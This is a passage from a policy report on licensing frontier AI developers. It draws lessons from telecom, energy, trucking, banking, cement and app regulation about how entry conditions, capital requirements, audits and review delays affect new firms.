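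One commissioner, in a dissent published as the FCC's *California Payphone Association Petition for Preemption of Ordinance No. 576 NS* (1997), concluded that the city's three steps together had created a monopoly. A city official had told one company that it could submit a proposal, but that the city "sees no need to add more sidewalk phones". The chosen company had nearly doubled its commission payments to the city. The commissioner also argued that the city could have required the same anti-crime features on every outdoor phone, which would have protected the public without excluding anyone.

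The dissent was more convincing about how the market worked. A company has little reason to spend money on a proposal after an official has told it the city isn't interested. But the majority had a fair point about evidence, because almost any company can claim that a rule makes its business impossible. Both sides agreed that neutral wording did not settle the matter.

### How the courts have used the test

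Federal appeals courts disagreed for years about how much a company had to prove. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that a rule was invalid if it might have the effect of prohibiting a service. It abandoned this reading in 2008, in a case about San Diego County's permits for mobile phone equipment, and required companies to prove an actual or effective prohibition.

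The Eighth Circuit had already taken the stricter view in 2007. Level 3, a network company, objected to the fees St Louis charged for using the space under its streets. It lost because it could not name any additional service it would have offered without the fees.

In 2018 the FCC tried to settle the question in its Small Cell Order, which dealt with the small cellular antennas that companies attach to street lights and similar structures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Circuits Apply 'California Payphone' Standard to Contrasting Wireless and Wireline Cases* (2023) explains that the FCC rejected several appeals courts' interpretations and returned to the "materially inhibits" test. The FCC applied the test to both section 253 and a parallel rule for mobile services. It also reasoned that high fees in one city could prevent a company from building elsewhere, so it generally limited fees to a city's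 reasonable costs.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the limits on fees in 2020. One judge dissented on this point because he thought the FCC had not explained why every fee above cost amounted to a prohibition. His criticism exposes the test's main weakness, which is that any fee leaves a company with less money, and courts can't tell from the word "materially" how much less is too much. In 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, so judges are now freer to interpret section 253 themselves.

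A similar clause could limit state AI laws. It would be narrower than the FRONTIER Act's override because it would remove only duties that kept developers out without a sufficient safety reason. New York's disclosure statement would almost certainly survive. A state law requiring every developer to have tens of billions of dollars in assets would keep most firms out, so the state would have to show that public safety required it.

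A start-up might struggle to use such a clause. Under the approach in the Level 3 case, it would have to identify a model that the rule had prevented it from building. A company that never raised its first investment could hardly produce that evidence, and it probably couldn't pay for the lawsuit.

### Europe's closed list of conditions

Since 2003, companies in the EU have not needed an individual licence to offer ordinary telephone or internet service. They operate under a "general authorisation", a set of rules that applies to every provider. Under the European Electronic Communications Code, adopted in 2018, a national regulator may ask a company to notify it before starting, but may not make the company wait for a decision. The notification contains little more than the company's name and address, a contact person, a short description of the service and the expected starting date. Companies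 still need individual rights to use radio frequencies and telephone numbers, which are limited in supply.

An annex to the Code lists the kinds of condition a country may attach to the general authorisation. These include rules on privacy, consumer protection, network security and interception by the police. The list does not include a requirement for experienced managers or minimum capital. Conditions must be proportionate, transparent and the same for companies in the same position. A regulator can fine a company that breaks them and, after serious or repeated breaches, stop it from providing the service.

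This approach limits the regulator more tightly than section 253 does. In the United States, a company that objects to a state's rule has to show that the rule keeps firms out of the market, whereas an EU regulator can impose only rules that are on the list. A similar list for AI would have prevented the American government from improvising conditions for Anthropic in June 2026, or at least given the company grounds to refuse them.

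A closed list is less suitable when the dangers are new. European legislators knew what could go wrong with a telephone network, but an AI regulator might discover a risk that its list didn't cover. It would then have to wait for a new law unless the legislature had also given it an emergency power. Entry by notification also works best when a bad company does limited harm before anyone stops it. Customers of a failed telephone company mostly just have to find another one, whereas all other households help to pay when a British energy supplier fails.

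### How Britain filled its energy market

Oxera's *Review of Ofgem's regulation of the energy supply market* (2022), which Ofgem commissioned after the failures, describes how Ofgem had relaxed its entry test. When the market first opened to competition, applicants had to submit business plans and financial statements. Ofgem largely dropped these requirements from 2003. In 2010 it also chose to keep allowing "supplier in a box" arrangements, in which intermediaries obtained licences and then sold or rented them to future suppliers, so the company that applied for a licence might never supply anyone.

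Ofgem did not formally refuse any application after 2002. But it told some applicants that it was inclined to refuse them, and they normally withdrew, so the entry test may have kept out a few of the worst applicants.

Watt-Logic (2022), an energy blog, reports that Dermot Nolan, a former head of Ofgem, called the licensing regime for energy retailers "permissive" and said that Ofgem's board had chosen it, with the government's encouragement, to attract new companies. Six large companies held more than 90 per cent of the market until 2015, and in 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) estimated that weak competition was costing customers £1.4 billion a year.

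It succeeded in that aim. The number of household suppliers rose from 12 in December 2010 to 70 in mid-2018, and by September 2021 the newcomers had about 40 per cent of the market. Some newcomers helped customers use less energy or use it at cheaper times. Many customers paid less for several years, including some who stayed with large suppliers that had cut prices to compete.

The rules after entry were also light. Suppliers did not have to keep a set amount of working capital or show that they managed their risks properly. The government also exempted small suppliers from some costs, such as the cost of a discount scheme for poorer households, which applied only to suppliers with more than 150,000 customers.

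### A "free bet" with customers' money

Oxera found that owners could build a large supplier with very little of their own money. They kept the profit if prices stayed low and could abandon the business at little or no cost if prices rose. Oxera called this a "free bet" and identified two ways of making it.

In the growth model, a supplier funded itself with its customers' advance payments, which worked until growth slowed. Many British households pay the same amount every month, building up credit in summer that they use in winter. A supplier could spend the summer credit on running the business, then use new customers' payments to buy energy for existing ones. It could also spend the money it collected for the Renewables Obligation, a scheme that supports green electricity, because suppliers paid this over only once a year.

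In the timing model, a company entered the market when wholesale energy was cheap and offered customers a low fixed price. It undercut rivals that had hedged by agreeing in advance what they would pay for energy they needed later. If wholesale prices then rose, the newcomer had to buy energy at the higher price while still charging customers the low fixed price.

The average wholesale price of gas rose from £16 per megawatt-hour in February 2021 to £92 in December. A typical household uses 12 megawatt-hours of gas a year. A supplier that had set a fixed price based on £16 and bought no gas in advance would have lost £76 per megawatt-hour at December prices, or £912 per household over a full year.

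Oxera could not determine how many suppliers used either model because Ofgem held too little information. However, the National Audit Office read the administrators' reports on 24 of the failed companies and found that 17 mentioned insufficient hedging. All the failed suppliers in Oxera's sample had liabilities greater than their assets.

### Who paid for the failures

The failures affected nearly four million households, though almost none lost their gas or electricity. Ofgem moved about 2.4 million customers of 28 suppliers to other companies. Bulb had about 1.6 million customers, too many to move easily, so the government paid for an administrator to run it. This cost £0.9 billion in the financial year 2021–22, not counting any money recovered from a sale. Octopus Energy later bought Bulb.

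The £2.7 billion for the other 28 suppliers came to about £94 per customer across the country. Nearly £2 billion of it went on wholesale energy. Britain caps the price of standard energy tariffs, so the companies that took over the customers could not charge them the full wholesale cost and recovered the difference from everybody's bills. Another £296 million covered missed payments to renewable energy schemes, and £217 million replaced the credit that customers had built up with their old suppliers. The National Audit Office stressed that the total was very uncertain.

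Better regulation would not have saved all of the £2 billion. Energy would still have been expensive in 2021, and Oxera considers part of the sum a transfer between groups of customers. Someone who had been on a cheap tariff for years might have gained overall, while a pensioner who had never switched supplier paid a share of the bill.

The price cap also makes it harder to blame the licensing rules alone. Ofgem updated the cap only every six months, so suppliers could not quickly pass on higher costs, and 18 of the 24 administrators' reports mentioned the cap. But most of the failed companies had sold fixed-price deals to more than half their customers, and could not have raised those prices even without a cap. The National Audit Office concluded that many would probably have failed anyway.

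### What a stricter entry test could have caught

Ofgem's 2019 entry test assessed whether applicants had appropriate resources, understood their obligations and were fit and proper to hold a licence. The test came too late to show whether it worked, because all seven new household suppliers that entered the market between July 2019 and June 2022 used licences granted under the old rules. A legislature that introduces an entry test therefore needs a rule for companies that already hold a licence but haven't started trading.

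A stricter entry test ten years earlier would have caught some problems. Officials who read business plans could have rejected a company that intended to fund itself from customers' credit balances, if the plan disclosed this. Requiring shareholders to invest their own money would have deterred owners who wanted to keep any profits while others bore the losses.

| Weakness | What officials could see at entry | What could catch it later |
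|---|---|---|
| Owners with little to lose | The money they had put in | Limits on dividends, minimum capital |
| Spending customers' credit | The business plan, if it was honest | A separate account or a guarantee |
| Too little hedging | A promise to hedge | Regular reports and stress tests |
| Growth faster than capital | A forecast | Capital that rises with customer numbers |

Most of what caused the suppliers to fail happened after they entered the market. Bulb entered in 2015 and had about 1.6 million customers when it failed six years later. A supplier repeatedly decides how much energy to buy in advance, so an official who approves its policy at entry learns little about its position years later. Shareholders can also take their initial investment back out as dividends. Even hedges offered limited protection, because owners could move valuable contracts to another company before declaring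 the supplier insolvent.

Continuing rules help only if someone enforces them. In January 2021 Ofgem introduced a financial responsibility principle, which required suppliers to manage any costs that others might bear if the supplier failed. Ofgem also added checks on suppliers as they grew and a power to demand an independent audit. In March it required every supplier to have a plan for keeping customers supplied if it left the market. Citizens Advice, a consumer organisation, found that only one of the 20 suppliers that failed before mid-November had such a plan.

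In *Market Meltdown*, Citizens Advice accused Ofgem of failing to take meaningful action on problems it already knew about. Members of Ofgem's board told the National Audit Office that other work, including the price cap, had left them little time for reform. An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position if it had to write its entry test, operating conditions and emergency procedures in the same two years.

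### Capital for every customer

Ofgem went further in July 2023 with a new capital requirement that would apply from the end of March 2025, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Summary of final determination* (2024). A supplier's adjusted net assets, roughly what it owns minus what it owes, must never fall below zero, and the target is £115 for each household customer that takes both gas and electricity. Ofgem also gained the power to order a supplier to protect customers' credit balances.

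This requirement grows with the company, unlike the Texas letter of credit, which is fixed. A supplier with 1,000 customers needs £115,000 to reach the target, while one the size of Bulb needs about £184 million. A newcomer can therefore start small, but it can't use its customers' money to grow quickly.

The target would not pay for another crisis like the last one. The failures cost about £1,100 for each of the 2.4 million customers whom Ofgem moved, nearly ten times the £115 target, and a supplier has probably lost most of its capital by the time it fails. GEMA, the authority that governs Ofgem, justified the target partly on the grounds that owners would take fewer risks once they had "skin in the game" and that it would spot a weakening supplier early enough to act. Utilita, a supplier that specialises in prepayment meters, appealed against the target, and Utility Week's *CMA dismisses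 Utilita appeal against Ofgem* reports that it lost on every ground.

Oxera had warned that stricter rules would raise barriers to entry and probably prices. Rachel Fletcher, a director of Octopus, told Utility Week that Ofgem's plans could bring back the "oligopoly we had in 2015". Her company had an interest in the matter because it had at one point been below Ofgem's capital target, though above the floor. It needed around £800 million, according to Traders Union's *Octopus Energy says it has met Ofgem capital buffer target*. Suppliers between the floor and the target can keep operating under an approved plan, but competitors complained that Octopus was still taking on customers. Octopus later said it had reached the target.

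An AI regulator would need a different measure from the £115 per customer, because a developer with no customers might have the most dangerous model. It could tie the required capital to the size of the training runs a developer planned, or to the payments it had promised and could not cancel. The second measure would need regular checks, because a start-up might pass a financial test with a year's money in the bank and sign a ten-year computing contract the following month.

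## Statistical studies of how rules affect entry

Britain gained dozens of energy suppliers while its entry test was loose, but low wholesale energy prices also attracted some of them. Economists therefore can't tell from a count of new firms how many entered because of the rules. They have to estimate how many would have entered under different rules. The best way is to compare two similar groups of firms when a new rule covers only one of them. National rules rarely exempt a comparable group, so researchers usually compare an industry before and after the change and try to account for whatever else changed.

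Statistical studies have measured how rules affect the entry of trucking companies, banks, cement plants and mobile apps. Entry into American trucking rose after Congress weakened a test of whether new service was needed, even though the safety rules stayed. Fewer new cement plants and apps appeared after governments imposed new requirements. The bank research shows how hard it is to separate the effect of regulation from the effect of a recession.

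### Trucking without a strict need test

From 1935, a company generally needed a certificate from the Interstate Commerce Commission to carry other people's goods by truck between American states. It had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and existing carriers could object that they already served the route. The commission granted few new certificates, so the old ones became valuable and companies bought and sold them.

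The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 weakened this need test but did not abolish it. An applicant still had to be fit, willing and able, and to show that its service would be useful to the public. But objectors now had to prove that the newcomer would harm the public interest, and showing that they would lose business to it was not enough by itself. Carriers still had to obey federal safety rules, and the Act set minimum insurance requirements, including $750,000 for most general freight.

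Thomas Gale Moore, an economist who favoured deregulation, put the number of licensed trucking carriers at more than 40,000 by 1990, over twice the number in 1980. This simple before-and-after comparison has flaws. The commission had already begun to approve more applications in the late 1970s, and some of the new carriers were drivers who had previously worked under another company's certificate, so they were not new to trucking. Demand is a poor explanation for the growth, though, because there was a deep recession in the early 1980s.

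Large trucks were involved in about a third fewer fatal crashes per mile in 1990 than in 1980. This decline can't be attributed to the Act, since the federal government also began paying states to inspect trucks at the roadside, and roads and vehicles improved. Thomas Corsi and Philip Fanara compared the accident records of individual carriers and found that new ones had more accidents for their size than established ones, which is consistent with the industry as a whole getting safer. Their finding is a reason to inspect new carriers more closely in their first years, which a need test doesn't do.

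The trucking case shows that the need test had been keeping out firms that were able and willing to meet the other requirements. Those requirements may also have deterred some entrants. For example, some drivers may have given up when they saw the price of insurance, but nobody can count them because Congress never removed the insurance rule.

### The disappearance of new American banks

The United States gained more than 130 new banks in an average year between 1976 and 2009, but four in total from 2010 to 2015. Many people blamed new rules for the drop. In 2009 the federal deposit insurer had begun requiring new banks to stick to their business plans for seven years instead of three, and in 2010 Congress had passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a large package of financial rules.

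In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2016) concluded that at least 75 per cent of the fall in new bank formation would have happened without any change in regulation. The economy was weak after the financial crisis, and interest rates were close to zero. Low rates are especially bad for a new bank, because it has no older loans still earning a higher rate and keeps much of its money in very short-term lending. In the working paper behind the article, Adams and Gramlich (2014) found that new banks' profit margins on interest had a correlation of 0.92 with the central bank's main rate, compared with 0.27 for large established banks.

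To separate the causes, they recorded whether each county got a new bank in each year. This gave them almost 118,000 observations, of which fewer than 3 per cent included a new bank. They then estimated how the chance of a new bank depended on the county's population and income, the interest rate and, for recent years, local unemployment and people's credit records. They also included a variable marking the years from 2010 onwards, to capture anything else that changed after the crisis.

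With the switch, they could ask what would have happened under different conditions:

| Economic conditions | Switch | New banks predicted in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Off | 136 |
| 2013 | Off | 34 |
| 2006 | On | 9 |

With the switch off, moving from the economy of 2006 to the economy of 2013 removes 102 of the 136 banks, or 75 per cent. Turning the switch on in the healthy economy of 2006 removes 127 of them, or about 94 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because either low interest rates or the new rules alone could have discouraged the same person from opening a bank.

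Regulation therefore did not necessarily cause the remaining 25 per cent. The switch captures the Dodd-Frank Act and the insurer's longer probation, but also any new caution among investors and any special effect of near-zero interest rates. No American county was exempt from the national rules, so Adams and Gramlich had no unregulated group for comparison. They accept that the effect of regulation alone, in an otherwise healthy economy, could be anywhere from nothing to almost the full 94 per cent.

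Established banks also expanded into far fewer new areas after the crisis, even though the insurer's longer probation did not apply to them. The probation therefore can't have been the whole cause of the decline in entry, but wider rules on capital or mortgages might have discouraged both new banks and expansion by established ones.

However, "at least" is too strong. In most of the alternative versions they tried, the economy explained between 61 and 86 per cent of the fall. The result also depends on assuming that a cut in interest rates from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent matters much more than a cut from 5 per cent to 4.1 per cent. When they assumed that cuts of the same size had the same effect, the economy explained less.

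Later experience has tested the interest-rate explanation. The Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the central bank, found that new banks used to peak at around 2.5 per cent of all banks in each economic cycle, and that this pattern ended with the recession of 2007–09. The main interest rate rose above 5 per cent in 2023, roughly its 2006 level, but only a handful of new banks opened that year and the next. That is much closer to the nine a year predicted for a healthy economy with the switch on than to 136.

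Something more lasting than low interest rates has evidently discouraged people from starting banks. *What dearth of new banks means for the industry's future*, an opinion piece in American Banker, cites Richmond Fed research as a sign that regulation played a significant part. A banker interviewed by the Richmond Fed said many of his younger colleagues think "it's just not worth it to start a bank today", and he blamed both regulation and the economy. But online lenders have also taken business that a small bank might once have won, and an investor can buy an existing bank instead of founding one. Regulation is a more plausible cause now than it was in 2016 because entry has not recovered, but this doesn't show how large a part regulation played.

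### Cement plants after the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments

*The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) examines how the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act affected entry into the US cement industry. A cement plant is expensive to build and has almost no other use. It needs a quarry and a kiln that can be over 450 feet long. Cement is so expensive to transport that producers sell most of it locally, and a typical regional market has about four producers.

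The amendments required every large polluter to get an operating permit, renew it every five years, monitor its emissions and report them regularly. Industry sources put the cost of a permit at $5 million to $10 million. Anyone building a new plant also had to pay environmental engineers to study its effect on local air and water, which cost another $5 million to $10 million. The government took 12 years to settle the new emission limits, so during the 1990s the amendments mostly required paperwork, testing and monitoring.

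Fifteen plants entered the cement industry between 1980 and 1990, and only four entered between then and 1998. Exits also fell, from 51 before 1990 to six afterwards. This pattern fits a rule that makes entry harder and leaves existing plants with less competition. A rule that made cement unprofitable to produce would normally drive existing plants out.

No company publishes what it would have cost to build a plant that it decided not to build. Ryan therefore inferred the costs from how firms behaved, in three steps:

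1. He estimated running costs from how much each plant produced, given the price of cement and the plant's capacity. If running costs had risen, plants would have produced less at the same price.
2. He estimated how often firms entered, left or expanded, depending on their own size and the size of their rivals.
3. He searched for the costs of building and entry that would make this behaviour profitable. If a market looks attractive and nobody enters, entry must cost more than it appears to.

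This approach is called a structural model because the researcher works out unobservable costs from an assumption about how firms make decisions. It separates running costs from sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market.

The estimated running cost rose by $2.41 a ton from about $32, well within the margin of error. The average sunk cost of entry, not counting the cost of the plant's capacity, rose 22 per cent, from $183 million to $223 million. This discouraged many entrants, because a firm in this industry enters only when it finds an unusually cheap opportunity. The chance that a potential entrant would face a sunk cost below $50 million fell from 9.6 per cent to 3.8 per cent.

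Ryan estimated that the amendments cost buyers and producers of cement between $810 million and $3.2 billion, mainly by weakening competition. Existing producers gained because they met little extra cost and faced fewer new rivals. An estimate based only on the price of permits and equipment would have predicted that they would lose. Ryan did not count the benefits of cleaner air, so his figures can't show whether the amendments were worth having.

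The increase of about $41 million is larger than the $10 million to $20 million that industry sources gave for the permit and the extra study. Part of the explanation may be that Ryan could not observe costs that a plant pays every year regardless of how much it produces, so he set them to zero. Monitoring and reporting are largely costs of this kind. Ryan treats $1 next year as worth 90 cents today, so a duty costing $4.5 million a year forever is equivalent to about $40 million paid at the start. A yearly condition could therefore appear in his results as a higher cost of entry. This makes economic sense because a company deciding whether to build has to count every future year of compliance, while an existing plant has already paid to build and will keep operating as long as it covers its running costs.

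The amendments may also explain less of the gap than they appear to. Any other change around 1990 that made firms reluctant to build, such as local opposition or the option of importing cement, would also raise the estimate. Imports nearly doubled between 1990 and 1998. There were only 19 entries in the whole period, and the increase in entry costs is barely statistically significant.

To combine data from different regional markets, Ryan also had to assume that firms in similar positions behaved the same way in every market, an assumption he calls critical. If firms in Texas and Ohio competed differently, their average behavior would not describe firms in either state, and the costs inferred from it would be unreliable. Otsu and Pesendorfer (2016) developed statistical tests for assumptions of this kind and applied them to Ryan's cement data.

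The cement case is best read as evidence about a mix of operating duties and an entry check on each new plant, with no test of the company's managers or finances. Under the amendments, existing plants also had to apply for permits, but only new plants had to go through the additional environmental study. This makes the study a barrier to entry even in Stigler's narrow sense.

### Mobile apps and the EU's data protection law

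The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the clearest case of a law that sets operating conditions without requiring a licence. The European Union passed it in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. Developers don't need official permission to publish an app. But they must generally ask users before using their data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and must let them see, correct and erase it, as NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* explains. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of yearly revenue, whichever is higher.

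Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They report that over a third of available apps left the store around the time the GDPR took effect, and that the rate of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent.

New entry was hard to measure because the researchers often discovered an app months after its launch. Apps launched near the end of the study had less time to be found, so a simple count would have shown a fall even if entry had not changed. The researchers therefore compared quarters by the apps found within three months of launch, then by those found within six months, and so on. They could then estimate how much launches in each quarter differed from those in earlier quarters.

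Some of the missing apps would have found users. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7 per cent, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40 per cent. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, a new cost would stop only the weak ones, and successful launches would hardly fall. Because launches of weak and successful apps fell by similar amounts, Janßen and colleagues conclude that success is very hard to predict. They estimate that the benefit users get from apps would be 32 per cent lower in the long run, not counting any privacy benefits that users fail to notice.

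Janßen and colleagues had no group unaffected by the GDPR for comparison. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 per cent of apps from EU developers disappeared. In Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the figure ranged from 37.7 to 50 per cent. Janßen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the law affected developers worldwide, since it covers anyone who handles the data of people in the EU. But the same figures would appear if something else had affected developers everywhere at the same time.

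Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, identify such a cause. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support newer versions of its software, and in their account it then removed outdated apps from its store on a large scale for the first time. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in late March 2018, another half a million by the end of April, and a further 750,000 or so between mid-May and October. On these figures, about 45 per cent of the fall came before the law took effect.

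That timing fits poorly with the theory of Janßen and colleagues, who predicted that existing apps would leave when the law took effect and not sooner. They also measured exits by quarter, so their figures combine Google's removals in April with departures in June. The estimate that the law drove out a third of all apps is therefore probably much too high.

Kollnig and Binns add that the total number of apps in Apple's store stayed almost constant over the same months. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Apple's store had fewer abandoned apps to lose. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and it charges developers $99 a year.

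The evidence for the fall in new apps is stronger. Entry into Apple's store also dropped by about half, from roughly 200,000 apps a quarter, which a clean-up by Google can't explain. The decline began before May 2018 in both stores, which may have been because developers saw the law coming or because the market was filling up. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, and one in 11 said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. That is well below half, but it leaves out people who dropped an idea before building anything and those who had left the business. The law very likely reduced entry, but the 47.2 per cent figure is better treated as the upper end of its effect.

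### Why conditions mattered more in some industries

| | What changed | What happened to entry | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucking | A weaker need test, with safety and insurance rules kept | Licensed carriers more than doubled in ten years | No unchanged group for comparison |
| Banks | New financial rules, a recession and very low interest rates | From over 130 a year to less than one | The causes arrived together |
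| Cement plants | Permits, monitoring and a study for each new plant | From 15 entries to four | Few entries and strong assumptions |
| Mobile apps | Data protection duties | Down by about half | A market that may have been filling up |

A trucker who met every safety and insurance rule could still fail the need test. When Congress weakened that test, firms that were already prepared to pay for everything else could enter. An operating condition only adds to a firm's costs, so its effect on entry depends on how large those costs are relative to the firm's expected earnings.

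Trucking conditions were light in this sense. A company with one truck pays to insure and maintain one truck, and if the business fails, it can sell the truck and recover much of what it spent on entry. A cement company can't sell a half-used quarry and a kiln for close to what they cost, so it may never recover any extra payment it makes at the start.

Apps need little investment, but most of them also earn very little. According to figures from Janßen and colleagues, apps on Google's system brought in about $96 billion in 2019, or around $50,000 for each app then available. Earnings varied hugely around that average. The third of apps that disappeared in 2018 had accounted for only about 3 per cent of use. A legal bill of a few thousand euros is trivial for a popular app but more than a year's income for many others. As the theory of fixed compliance costs predicts, such a bill weighs most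 heavily on very small firms, which are typical of this industry.

Demand can affect entry more than the rules do. Truckers entered during a recession because the old rules had kept them waiting, while new banks stopped opening in a recession that directly hurt bank profits. A regulator that looked only at the number of new firms would have rated its rules too favorably in a boom and too unfavorably in a slump.

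### What carries over to frontier AI

No current proposal for licensing AI developers includes a need test, so a legislature could not bring in many qualified developers by removing one. The trucking case is mainly a reason not to add such a test later, for example by letting established developers object that the market already has enough models.

Cement is the closest match to frontier AI among the four. Each market has a few producers, entry is expensive, and much of the spending is lost if the firm fails. A developer can resell its chips, but it can't recover the electricity and staff time that went into a model nobody wants. If AI followed the same pattern, established developers would gain from conditions that they could easily meet and that discouraged new rivals. Legislators therefore have a reason to look closely at any duty that applies only to new developers or new facilities.

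The 22 per cent increase itself doesn't apply to AI developers. A duty that costs $20 million would add 10 per cent to the spending of a company planning to spend $200 million, but only 0.4 per cent to that of one planning to spend $5 billion. Transport costs also protect cement producers from distant competitors, whereas a developer can sell its model all over the world. Stricter conditions in one country might therefore move entry abroad instead of preventing it, in which case a study of that country alone would overstate the loss.

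The results for apps provide little evidence about companies that train frontier models, because those companies have thousands of employees or billions from investors. The results are more relevant to the small firms that build products on those models. ControlAI's proposed licence for applications would cover such firms. Even a licence granted automatically could discourage many of them if applying took a week of a lawyer's time.

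If nobody can tell at the start which newcomers will succeed, conditions that discourage new firms will discourage some good ones. This finding about apps may still apply to frontier AI. Developers launched about 100,000 apps a quarter even after entry had halved, so users had plenty of choice. But frontier AI has five to ten leading firms in the United States, so losing one strong newcomer could noticeably affect prices or the direction of research.

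The effect of an AI licence would also be very hard to measure because so few developers enter the market. Ryan had 19 entries over almost two decades, spread across more than 20 regional markets, and still needed strong assumptions to estimate an effect. Frontier AI is close to a single world market, and a year with one new developer instead of two could easily be chance. If entry stopped after a licensing law passed, critics would blame the law while supporters pointed to the price of chips, much as people argued over the missing banks.

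A regulator could collect better evidence from the start. It could record how long each application took, how much the applicant spent on it, and how many companies asked about a licence and then gave up. It could also check how many developers had spending or training compute just below the legal threshold. An unusual cluster there would be a sign that companies were avoiding the conditions, and it would appear years before anyone could draw a conclusion from the number of new firms.

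## What licence conditions would cost a new frontier developer

Training one of the most capable AI models costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even if an outside audit cost several million dollars a year, the fee alone would rarely keep out a company that could afford to train such a model. Bigger risks to a new developer are a long wait for permission, a shortage of qualified assessors, and having to pay for expensive security before it has any customers.

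### What it costs to reach the frontier

Training runs have become much more expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* uses estimates of $50,000 for training OpenAI's GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of training programmes for the leading models of 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, an estimate that comes partly from a consultancy. Training costs have increased about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if that continues, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

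The final training run is only part of what a developer spends on computing. Anthropic had to publish its accounts in its *Form S-1* (2026) before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this, or about $1 billion a month, went on training, research and the company's own use of its models.

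A newcomer can rent computing power instead of building a one-gigawatt data centre, which costs nearly $40 billion. But it still needs people who have trained large models before. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes the leading laboratories' know-how as something "money alone does not buy".

### What audits and paperwork cost

We assume a light audit of a frontier developer costs $600,000 and continuous auditing costs $5 million a year. Real prices could be well above these while auditors are scarce.

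*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) both repeat two estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act, one of up to €400,000 for some types of AI system and the other of up to 17 per cent of a system's cost. For a $1 billion training run, the second would come to $170 million, several hundred times the first. The percentage is a poor guide to costs at the frontier because it dates from 2021, before the EU had written its rules for general-purpose models, and because a lawyer doesn't need ten times as long to review a training run that costs ten times as much.

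At the assumed price, a light audit has become cheap compared with training. It would have cost 12 times as much as training GPT-2, but only about 1.5 per cent as much as training GPT-4 and 0.06 per cent as much as a $1 billion training run.

A developer may need more than one audit, though. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that a certificate should lapse or go back for review when the model changes materially, though it notes that experts haven't agreed on how large a change should count. Ball (2025) observed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers were updating their models almost weekly. If four updates a year each needed a $600,000 review, the developer would pay $2.4 million a year.

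### The same bill for a small firm and a large one

Suppose a licence costs a developer $30 million a year: $5 million for a continuous audit, $15 million for 30 extra staff at $500,000 each, and $10 million for secure premises and outside testing. These figures are all assumptions.

| Yearly cost | Start-up spending $1 billion, with no revenue | Firm earning $600 million | Firm earning $20 billion | Anthropic at its mid-2026 pace, $46 billion |
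|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000, a light audit | 0.06% of spending | 0.1% of revenue | 0.003% | 0.001% |
| $5 million, a continuous audit | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.025% | 0.01% |
| $30 million, the assumed total | 3% | 5% | 0.15% | 0.07% |

The burden can shrink quickly as a share of revenue when a developer grows. According to Anthropic's own accounts, its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The assumed burden of $15 million per half-year would have been 1.3 per cent of revenue in the first period and 0.09 per cent in the second.

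In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had only about 2 per cent of its revenue, roughly $23 million, left after serving customers, paying partners and marketing. The $15 million for compliance would have taken more than half of that. A year later, it had 66 per cent left, nearly $11 billion.

On the other hand, Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing in the first half of 2025, twice its revenue, and needed outside money to do it. The licence conditions would have added only 0.6 per cent to that spending, and the investors who funded the computing would probably not have withdrawn over the extra cost. A fixed cost of this size is a more serious obstacle for a developer that has to fund itself from sales.

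### The cost of waiting

A start-up that spends $50 million a month will spend $150 million while it waits three months for approval to sell its model, 30 times the cost of a $5 million audit. Some of that spending is still useful, because staff can start on the next model during the wait.

A finished model loses value while its developer waits for review. Ball estimated that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly 12 months. If the cost falls steadily, a competitor could match a $1 billion model for about $825 million after one month, $560 million after three and $320 million after six. Both the estimate and this calculation are rough, but they suggest that a review of three or four weeks would do limited harm and a queue of six months could ruin a newcomer. An established developer also loses by waiting, but its older models keep earning money.

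An order to stop work can harm a small developer more than a slow review. Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter that criticises the FRONTIER Act, argues that the developer may never recover, because investors leave and engineers take other jobs before the case ends. It calls for early review of any decision that halts development, and argues that whoever made the decision should have to explain it.

Legislators know little about how long a proper assessment takes. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish how long they took to build each model and how long an independent team took to check it. Those numbers would help a licensing authority set a realistic deadline. But the paper opposes letting developers set it, and warns that reviewers can finish on time and still be wrong.

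### Too few assessors

Even a short assessment causes a long delay if nobody is free to do it. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a small pool of technical experts, many of whom own shares in the companies they would examine. It proposes barring lead auditors from holding such shares directly, but allowing other team members to hold them if they disclose them. People who had recently left a developer could do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. These compromises weaken auditors' independence to make it easier to find enough staff.

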